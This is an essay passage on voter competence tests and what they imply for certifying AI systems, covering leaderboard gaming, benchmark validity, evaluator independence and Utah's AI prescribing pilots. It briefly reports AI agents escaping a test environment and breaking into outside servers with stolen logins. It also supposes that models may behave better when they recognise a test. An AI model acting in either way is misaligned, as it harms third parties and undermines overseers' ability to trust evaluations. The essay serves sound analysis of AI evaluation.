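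An invented example shows how both claims can be true. Suppose schooling raises anyone's chance of judging a policy correctly by 10 percentage points, but growing up rich lowers it by 15 points when the policy concerns housing for the poor. If poor people without schooling judge these policies correctly 55 per cent of the time, rich people with schooling do so only 50 per cent of the time. Educating everyone would improve these decisions, but if only the rich have had schooling, giving extra votes to people with schooling would make them worse.

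A government could try to correct the sample by giving extra votes to a group of educated people chosen to match the whole population by race, class and gender. Estlund replies that someone could then ask about religion, and then about features that are hard to measure, such as prejudice. There might also be a harmful feature that nobody has thought of. He does not claim to know that such features exist, but he thinks a reasonable person could suspect hidden biases of this kind, and he holds that political power needs a justification that every reasonable person could accept.

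Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, restate the point as a problem of selection bias: choosing people for one quality also selects for others. Learning about politics takes a lot of time and brings an individual voter little benefit, so many of those who do it may be strong partisans. An exam would then select for partisanship along with knowledge, even if none of its questions were about parties.

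Brennan's main reply is that the objection would count equally against a minimum voting age. Adults know more than children, but a reasonable person could worry that adults' biases outweigh this, for example because adults can run up public debts for their children to repay. Few people think this makes a minimum voting age illegitimate. Estlund admits in a footnote that excluding children raises an important challenge to his argument, but he doesn't answer it. He also accepts that the objection applies to arguments for equal voting. If nobody can show that the educated would govern better, nobody can show that equal voting leads to better government either, so a defence of equal votes has to rest on something else, such as fairness.

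In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, Brennan argues that some forms of epistocracy escape the objection altogether. One may be a scheme Kogelmann describes, in which people who pass a test also vote on behalf of everyone in their demographic group who failed. A poor minority would keep its full voting weight even if few of its members passed. Estlund could still answer that those who pass may differ from the rest of their group in ways that matter.

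The historical cases support half of Estlund's objection. The people who passed, or who got extra votes, were never a representative sample. In Belgium they were better off than other voters, and at the British universities they were mostly men. There is much less evidence for the other half, that their shared outlook outweighed what they knew. Kenya's separate count of 1957 shows that people with three votes and people with one could strongly prefer different candidates, but the figures don't show which group judged better.

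Registrars in the Southern states passed white people who could not read and failed Black schoolteachers, so they selected voters by race rather than knowledge. The injustice of the resulting governments shows what happens when one race controls the vote, but it is not evidence of how an electorate chosen for its education would govern.

### Can anyone identify competent voters?

Kogelmann sets aside capture and hidden bias and asks whether even honest experts could identify competent voters. He begins with Brennan's own list of how electorates go wrong, which includes voting out of racism or greed. A well-informed person who reasons carefully can still vote for either reason. Kogelmann concludes that a competent voter needs good reasoning, knowledge of current events, knowledge of social science, moral knowledge, and the motivation to act on it.

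An exam can test the first three fairly well. It can also test whether someone reasons carefully about moral questions, which may be a rough sign of moral knowledge. But it cannot test motivation, because anyone can claim to want to do what is right.

Kogelmann thinks any proxy for good character would become less reliable if the state used it to decide who can vote. Suppose that people who volunteer tend to be well motivated, and the state therefore gives the vote to those who pass the exam and volunteer for a certain number of hours a month. People who simply want to vote will start volunteering too, so volunteering will become a worse sign of good motivation. One could object that a single vote is worth too little to justify the effort. Kogelmann answers that people vote largely to express support for their side, and points out that sports fans spend a lot of time and money on teams whose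 results they cannot affect.

Mill and the Belgian legislators worried that people would acquire a qualification in name only, and proposed rules to prevent it. There is less evidence that this happened. In Belgium the share of voters with extra votes rose by only about three percentage points between the first register and 1911, and growing prosperity could account for some of that. Few men would buy a house or take a degree merely to get a second vote. Kogelmann's argument is stronger for proxies that are easy to acquire, such as a few hours of volunteering, than for expensive ones, though expensive proxies tend to favour people with money.

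Brennan would not need a test of motivation if most people already vote for the common good, and he cites many studies that he thinks show they do. Kogelmann replies that the studies mostly show only that narrow self-interest does not explain people's political choices. In several of them, party loyalty or racial prejudice explained those choices better, and neither is a moral motive.

An exam for knowledge and reasoning alone might still be an improvement, but Kogelmann thinks this is an open empirical question. Removing some causes of bad decisions helps only if it doesn't make the remaining ones worse. In his example, a car with two possible faults is more dangerous than a car with five if the two happen more often. Excluding a group also removes a deterrent. In the American election of 2020, 58.4 per cent of eligible non-white voters cast a ballot, compared with 70.9 per cent of white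 voters, but politicians still had to consider that more non-white voters might turn out next time. They wouldn't have to consider this for people who were barred from voting because they had failed an exam.

*Rational Incompetence of Voters* (2025) argues that reasonable, informed voters can still be incompetent under certain conditions because of the way information reaches them, even if nobody misleads them. Experts have the same problem. An exam would pass such people because they meet its standard.

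No government that ran a competence franchise solved the problem of identification, and most hardly tried. None could measure political competence except by the rule it was using, so none knew how many mistakes the rule made. Modern surveys of political knowledge are much better than anything available to a Belgian mayor or an American registrar, and the old failures do not prove that a good test of knowledge is impossible, although Kogelmann's point about motivation would apply even to a perfect test.

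### What happened when less-educated voters got the vote

If uneducated voters make government worse, it should have got worse when more of them could vote. Economists have studied two good tests of this: the end of Southern literacy tests in 1965 and the introduction of electronic voting machines in Brazil in the 1990s.

Cascio and Washington asked whether state governments in the South gave more money to Black communities once Black residents could vote. They combined comparisons of funding before and after 1965, between counties with larger and smaller Black populations, and between the seven Southern states that had literacy tests and the four that did not. Suppose one Georgia county has a Black population share ten percentage points higher than another, and its state funding grows by 8 percentage points more after 1965. If the difference in growth between two similar counties in Tennessee,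 which had no test, is 3 percentage points, the estimated effect of ending the test is the remaining 5 points.

The study found that, over about fifteen years, state money per person rose five per cent more for each additional ten percentage points of Black population share. For the average county in a state that had used a test, this meant 12.4 per cent more state money per person. A later version of the study put the figure at 16.4 per cent, as quoted in Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015). The money mattered because states supplied nearly 40 per cent of local government revenue, and almost three-quarters of these transfers went to education. School enrolment among Black teenagers rose in the same places.

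The two groups of states had followed similar trends before 1965. The result also held after allowing for school desegregation, Black political activism and the redrawing of legislative districts. It reflects a change in whom white politicians tried to please rather than Black politicians taking over, since the South had no Black governors in this period and few Black legislators. George Wallace promised "segregation forever" when he became governor of Alabama in 1963, but at his 1971 inauguration he said that the state belonged to Black and white people alike. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2020) reports that the Voting Rights Act also raised Black workers' wages and narrowed the gap with white workers.

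This was clearly better government for people whose schools the state had severely underfunded, but it is weak evidence about competence. Cascio and Washington call the Southern literacy test "more aptly characterized as a test of skin color than of literacy". Many of the people who gained the vote in 1965 could already read, so the study mainly measures the effect of ending racial exclusion.

Brazil is a better test because the obstacle there really was reading and writing, though nobody had designed it as an obstacle. Until 1994 voters had to write a candidate's name or five-digit number on a paper ballot with only written instructions. In 1998 voters in the state of São Paulo had to choose one of 1,265 candidates for the state legislature and vote for four other offices on the same day. Nearly a quarter of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note, and officials threw out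 huge numbers of blank or faulty ballots. The new voting machines had a keypad like a telephone's, showed the candidate's photograph and warned voters who had typed a wrong number.

Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, estimated the machines' effect from the way the government introduced them. In 1998 there were not enough for everyone, so with few exceptions only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters got them. Towns just above and just below that number were otherwise very similar. In the state legislature elections, about 78 per cent of votes cast were valid in towns just below the line, compared with about 90 per cent in towns just above it. Turnout was the same on both sides, and there was no such gap in 1994, when everyone used paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines. The machines raised the share of valid votes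 by 14.7 points in towns with more illiteracy and by 9.2 points in those with less, which suggests that most of the votes that would otherwise have been invalid came from less-educated people.

Health spending was a state matter, so Fujiwara then compared whole states. In a state where 70 per cent of voters lived in the larger municipalities, 70 per cent switched to machines in 1998 and the other 30 per cent in 2002. In a state with the opposite balance, most voters switched in 2002. Health spending grew faster in the first kind of state after 1998 and in the second kind after 2002, as it should have if the machines affected policy. Few other causes would follow that timetable.

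Fujiwara estimates that effectively giving the vote to about a tenth of the electorate raised states' health spending by 34 per cent over eight years. Poorer Brazilians relied on public health care much more than richer ones. Among mothers with little education, the share who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of babies born underweight fell by half a percentage point. Fujiwara found no such effects for better-educated mothers.

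*Winners and Losers of the Ballot* finds that the machines also moved votes towards candidates with a realistic chance of winning, perhaps because those candidates were better at telling supporters which number to type. Some of the policy change could therefore have come from which candidates gained, as well as from whose votes now counted.

Both studies are evidence against the simple prediction that letting less-educated people vote makes government worse for everyone, but they do not show that the new voters were competent. A mother who relies on a public clinic can know that it needs money without knowing anything about inflation or trade, which Brennan would also want her to know about. The studies also measure where money went, and someone can see a shift in spending as overdue fairness or as voters taking other people's taxes for themselves. Healthier babies are harder to dismiss this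 way, but a larger share of the budget for health meant a smaller share for something else, and a full account should include what was lost.

Even results that were good in every respect would not refute Brennan's argument from rights, because he thinks an incompetent decision wrongs people whether or not it turns out well. The studies bear more directly on his second claim, that restricting the vote would produce better policies. To test that claim properly, researchers would have to measure what individual voters knew, change how much power the knowledgeable had in some places but not others, and judge the results by a standard that both sides accepted. Birthweight might serve as part of such a standard, but nobody had tested what voters in Brazil knew.

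## What the record implies for certifying AI systems

An AI system is in some ways much easier to test than a voter. Researchers can put thousands of questions to it in a day, ask them again in different words and keep every answer. But somebody still has to choose the questions, run the test and decide what counts as a pass. In 2025 and 2026 the companies that built the leading systems did much of this work themselves. Like the Southern registrars who wanted certain applicants to fail, these companies had an interest in the result, but they wanted their own systems to pass.

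### Who chooses the test

Public claims about an AI model's ability usually rely on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Chatbot Arena, an influential ranking that began in 2023, lets the public do the scoring. Anyone can type in a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The ranking therefore reflects what users like, and they may prefer an answer because it is friendly or well laid out. A high rank is only indirect evidence that a model's answers are correct.

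*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked best. Meta privately tested as many as 27 versions in a single month before it released its Llama 4 models.

To see why this inflates scores, suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions, and luck typically moves each score up or down by 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points above that version's true level. It is fine to test many versions and release the best one, but it is a mistake to publish the winning score as a fair measure of that version. A fresh test of the chosen version would remove the inflation.

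Some companies also got far more practice material than others. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared less than a third. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Part of that gain may be real, since the model was learning to handle the kinds of requests people make. But the researchers worry that much of it comes from learning the test and would not carry over to other work.

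Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and Cohere entered its own private versions to measure how much the practice helped. They also accepted that private testing has legitimate uses, because it lets developers try unfinished models anonymously. They proposed publishing every score and allowing perhaps three private versions at a time. Their data end in April 2025 and are not evidence of how the site has worked since.

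Even an honestly reported score can measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About 78 per cent of the benchmark papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Only 53 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used statistical methods to check whether differences between models might be due to chance.

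These percentages are approximate, because pairs of experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately. The benchmarks also date from 2024 or earlier. About four-fifths of them scored at least some answers by whether they exactly matched a set answer. Exact matching keeps the marker's opinions out of the result, but it can mark a sensible answer wrong. Competence franchises had the same basic problem, and people who wrote that policemen "don't hurt us" failed under New York's answer key, which worked in much the same way.

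Neither study is about voting, so the parallels with registrars and answer keys are inferences from the historical cases. The studies' findings on selective reporting and weak validity do not depend on those cases.

### Examinations written for people

More than a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed drew on human examinations or other existing material. One popular source is the AIME, an American school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score does not show that a model can handle harder arithmetic, though many current models may well be able to.

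Professional examinations have a similar weakness. A medical licensing examination works for people partly because examiners can assume that candidates have spent years around patients, and that a candidate who can answer a question will normally still be able to answer it if it is slightly reworded. Bean and colleagues point out that small changes in wording can alter a language model's answer. Human examinations rarely check for this, since they seldom ask the same question twice. The questions may also have been in the model's training data.

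New York's educators made a related mistake when they applied evidence about one population to another. They tried out their voting test on schoolchildren, but many adults probably found it harder than the trial suggested. Certifying a model with an exam designed for students repeats the mistake, except that the exam is likely to be easier for the model, which has read far more examination material than any student. Its marks may therefore overstate how well it would do in a clinic.

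The obvious remedy is to compare test scores with performance on real work. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query that somebody needed.

If a model can recognise a test and behaves better during one, a pass may also reveal little about how it will behave at work. The voting tests did not raise this difficulty, because an applicant in Louisiana always knew that she was taking a test, but knowing it could not help her to read. Good behaviour is easier to fake, so Kogelmann's argument that no exam can test motivation is even stronger for machines than for voters.

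### Who runs the test

Developers test their own models before release and publish the results in system cards. This is reasonable because they know their systems best, can find problems before the public does, and may have to keep some details from criminals or competitors. Outside evaluators can check the developers' results, but they usually depend on the developers for access.

A dispute at OpenAI in 2026 showed how fragile that arrangement can be. In July the company revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped their test environment and used stolen login details to break into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

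Chan (2026) reports both sides for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI accused the three researchers of a "breach of trust". It said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

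OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. A company that has just had a serious security failure has good reason to control information about it. But employees who believe they could lose their jobs for telling an evaluator too much will say less, even if OpenAI was entirely justified in these three cases. Louisiana's registrars had a similar reason to please the state board, which could dismiss them at will. The comparison is only partial, because the registrars ran the test themselves, while the OpenAI researchers were supplying information to investigators.

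Giving evaluators a role in law is one way to make them less dependent. Anthropic, another leading developer, circulated a draft bill in the US Congress that would do this, and Politico published the text on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to report any imminent risk to it within 72 hours. They would need no licence and could certify themselves. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

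Critics compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute, said that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft put the company's business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

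Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said policymakers had wanted to know what the company's existing proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything it hoped to see in law. Anthropic also promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws, calling the wording "not precise enough".

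The voting cases give the critics some support. An evaluator that can choose its own standard has much of the freedom that Southern registrars had. The ban on fees that depend on the result would remove the crudest form of bribery, but an evaluator paid the same for a pass or a fail may still lose next year's contract if it fails its client's system.

Licensing also carries a risk because it gives power to whoever issues the licences. George Denman warned the Commons in 1866 that the people who appointed the examiners could decide who passed, and Southern registrars were public officials. A government could favour evaluators that were easy on a developer it liked or hard on one it disliked. It would probably be safer to have one public body set the standard, another assign evaluators to developers, and a court or tribunal hear complaints about both. This proposal is an inference from what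 went wrong with voting tests, and nobody has shown that it would work for AI.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has tried certification in stages. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system issues initial prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatments, using photographs of the face and structured medical information. It serves adults, prescribes no oral medicines and does not treat severe acne.

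The company published the stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample of prescriptions, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

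For the third stage, ABC News reports monthly reviews of a 10 per cent sample, while ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly reviews of a sample. To move up a stage, the system must agree with physicians in 95 per cent of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

The state negotiates terms such as this standard case by case with each company, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, so the standards vary. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a stricter one for Legion, whose system renews prescriptions and watches for signs such as suicidality and mania. The system must agree with physicians in more than 98 per cent of its first 250 cases and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. A mistake there could be far more dangerous than a mistake about acne cream, which may justify the difference. But these companies help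 to set their own pass marks, which people applying to a registrar to vote could not do.

The reviewing physicians are not fully independent either, because the team overseeing the pilot includes Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul. Fadul knows the system well and could be a demanding reviewer, but outside physicians would have less reason to want the system to pass.

Utah's doctors had already objected to an earlier pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* reports that 11 of the 14 board members signed a letter in April 2026 asking the state to suspend the pilot. They said they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

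In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused the board's request. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory, but they promised to involve it more in future. Nolla worked with the board before its own launch, so the doctors' complaint may have changed how the state proceeds.

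In these pilots, the agreement exempts a company from certain state licensing rules for a limited time, but Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asked whether Nolla's system counts as a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed federal review before the pilot began.

Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the waiver is not an endorsement or approval of Nolla's technology. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm, and injured patients can still seek remedies under any law that the state has not waived. All parties must agree in writing to any change to the safety plan. As written, these terms give patients better protection than most rejected voters had.

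### What the pilot can and cannot detect

The first stage mainly tests whether the system makes the choices that physicians would make for the patients who sign up. Nolla reported before the pilot that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations. A trial of 100 people is too small to distinguish a system slightly above the 95 per cent target from one slightly below it. Over 100 cases, a system with a true agreement rate of 96 per cent has about a one in five chance of missing the target, and a system with a true rate of 92 per cent has nearly a one in five chance of meeting it.

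Rare harms are much harder to detect. The table shows the chance that no serious adverse event occurs during the trial, for three invented rates of harm:

| True rate of serious harm | No event in 100 patients | No event in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Under 1% |
| 1 in 500 | 82% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |

Five hundred patients would almost certainly expose a system that seriously harmed 1 patient in 100. They would probably miss one that harmed 1 in 1,000, which could still injure many people once a whole country used it. Acne creams are unlikely to be that dangerous, so this matters more if a government wants to copy the scheme for riskier decisions.

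Sampling in the third stage catches fewer mistakes. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions and 10 are mistakes that no patient notices. A physician who checks a random 100 will find one of the 10 on average, and has about a one in three chance of finding none. The rule that physicians review every side effect helps catch mistakes that cause obvious harm, but not those that leave a patient using an ineffective cream for months.

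Agreement with physicians also doesn't prove that a system is right. If most physicians favour an outdated treatment, a system that copies them will score well and a better system will score badly. The physicians in the first stage review a prescription the AI has already written, and some may approve a choice they would not have made themselves. The test would be harder if they wrote their own prescriptions first and these were compared with the AI's.

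Utah has so far learned more about the safety of Doctronic's AI system than about its benefits. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months of the pilot. The company rated the system's disagreements with clinicians as minor-to-moderate risks at worst, and outside testers found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages.

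Checking safety first makes sense. But the main argument for such systems is that they will help people who would otherwise go without care, and a test of agreement cannot confirm that they do. Utah does plan to find out what happens to the people its systems treat, a follow-up New York did not do for its literacy test.

### Where machines differ from voters

A person who wrongly failed a voting test lost a share in their own government, whereas a machine that wrongly fails a certification test loses nothing comparable unless it has interests of its own. False admission therefore matters more relative to false exclusion for machines than it did for voters. In the invented voting test, the lower pass mark produced 9 false exclusions and 8 false admissions, and the higher one produced 18 and 2. If a false admission counts ten times as much as a false exclusion, the weighted totals are 89 for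 the lower mark and 38 for the higher one.

False exclusion still harms the people whom the machine could have helped. Doctronic's founders argue that the real risk is the present system, where patients run out of medicine because they cannot get a renewal in time. They cite 125,000 deaths a year among people who do not take their medication as prescribed. That figure includes people who stop for other reasons, so it does not show how many lives faster renewals would save. But it is fair to compare an imperfect machine with the care that people actually get, much as Brennan wants to compare an imperfect voter exam with democracy as it is.

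One incompetent voter among a million does very little damage, and unrelated mistakes can partly cancel out, as Ernest Solvay told the Belgian Senate. But a government might use a single AI system for every case, and that system could repeat a mistake whenever the same facts came up. Certifying it would be closer to appointing one official to decide everything than to adding one voter to the register.

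The people affected by a machine's decisions need a way to appeal them, and an appeal procedure for developers would not give them one. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, has been testing AI to preapprove several kinds of treatment. Federal officials say that checking treatments in advance can reduce fraud and contain costs, but Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous". A patient whose treatment is held up needs much the same things as an applicant whom a registrar turned away: a reason, a decision from somebody else, and an answer in time to matter.

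Some differences make machines easier to certify than voters. A government can retest a machine every month, or withdraw it at short notice, without taking away anyone's rights. Gladstone complained that James Clay's examination would give people the vote for life, but a certificate for an AI system can expire after a year, as Utah's agreement with Nolla does. The certificate can also cover only one version, which matters because developers update their models. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on a public leaderboard was the one customers could use.

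The most important difference is whether a decision can be checked against a result that nearly everyone accepts. Utah could check its test this way because physicians can eventually see whether a patient's acne has cleared. None of the governments that tested voters had such a check on political competence, and a government that wanted an AI system to set taxes would not have one either. It could test whether the system predicted revenue accurately, but it could not test in the same way whether the system had struck the right balance between taxpayers and people who rely on public services, because citizens disagree about what that balance is.

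### Would it be epistocracy?

These lessons about errors, appeals and expiry dates are inferences from the voting cases. Published work deals more fully with whether competence could justify giving an AI system authority at all. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) discusses the philosopher Jäger's definition of an authority, which requires superior knowledge in a particular field, at a particular time, for a particular purpose. On that definition, a system could be an authority on acne this year without being one on anything else, so a certificate of general competence would make little sense.

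Being an authority on a subject is also different from having the right to decide. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes deference to an AI's supposedly superior political judgement as "a new form of epistocracy". It argues that legitimate power rests on authorisation that people can withhold, for instance at an election. If people believed that a system was superintelligent, nobody would seem qualified to overrule it, and the authorisation would become unconditional. The paper accepts AI as a tool that helps citizens work out what they collectively think, but rejects making the tool's conclusions binding. Estlund's reply to earlier epistocrats, that knowing better does not make someone the boss, supports much the same conclusion.

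A defender of AI decision-making could answer that authority stays conditional if the certificate expires and officials can revoke it. This is a good answer for Utah's pilots, because the state can cancel an agreement and patients can go back to their doctors, but it becomes weaker as people lose the ability to check the system's work. Bertsou and colleagues, in a chapter of the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warn that AI can make public decisions harder to understand, question and hold accountable. To revoke a certificate for good reasons, officials need a way to discover that the system has gone wrong. They also need enough trained people to take over its work.
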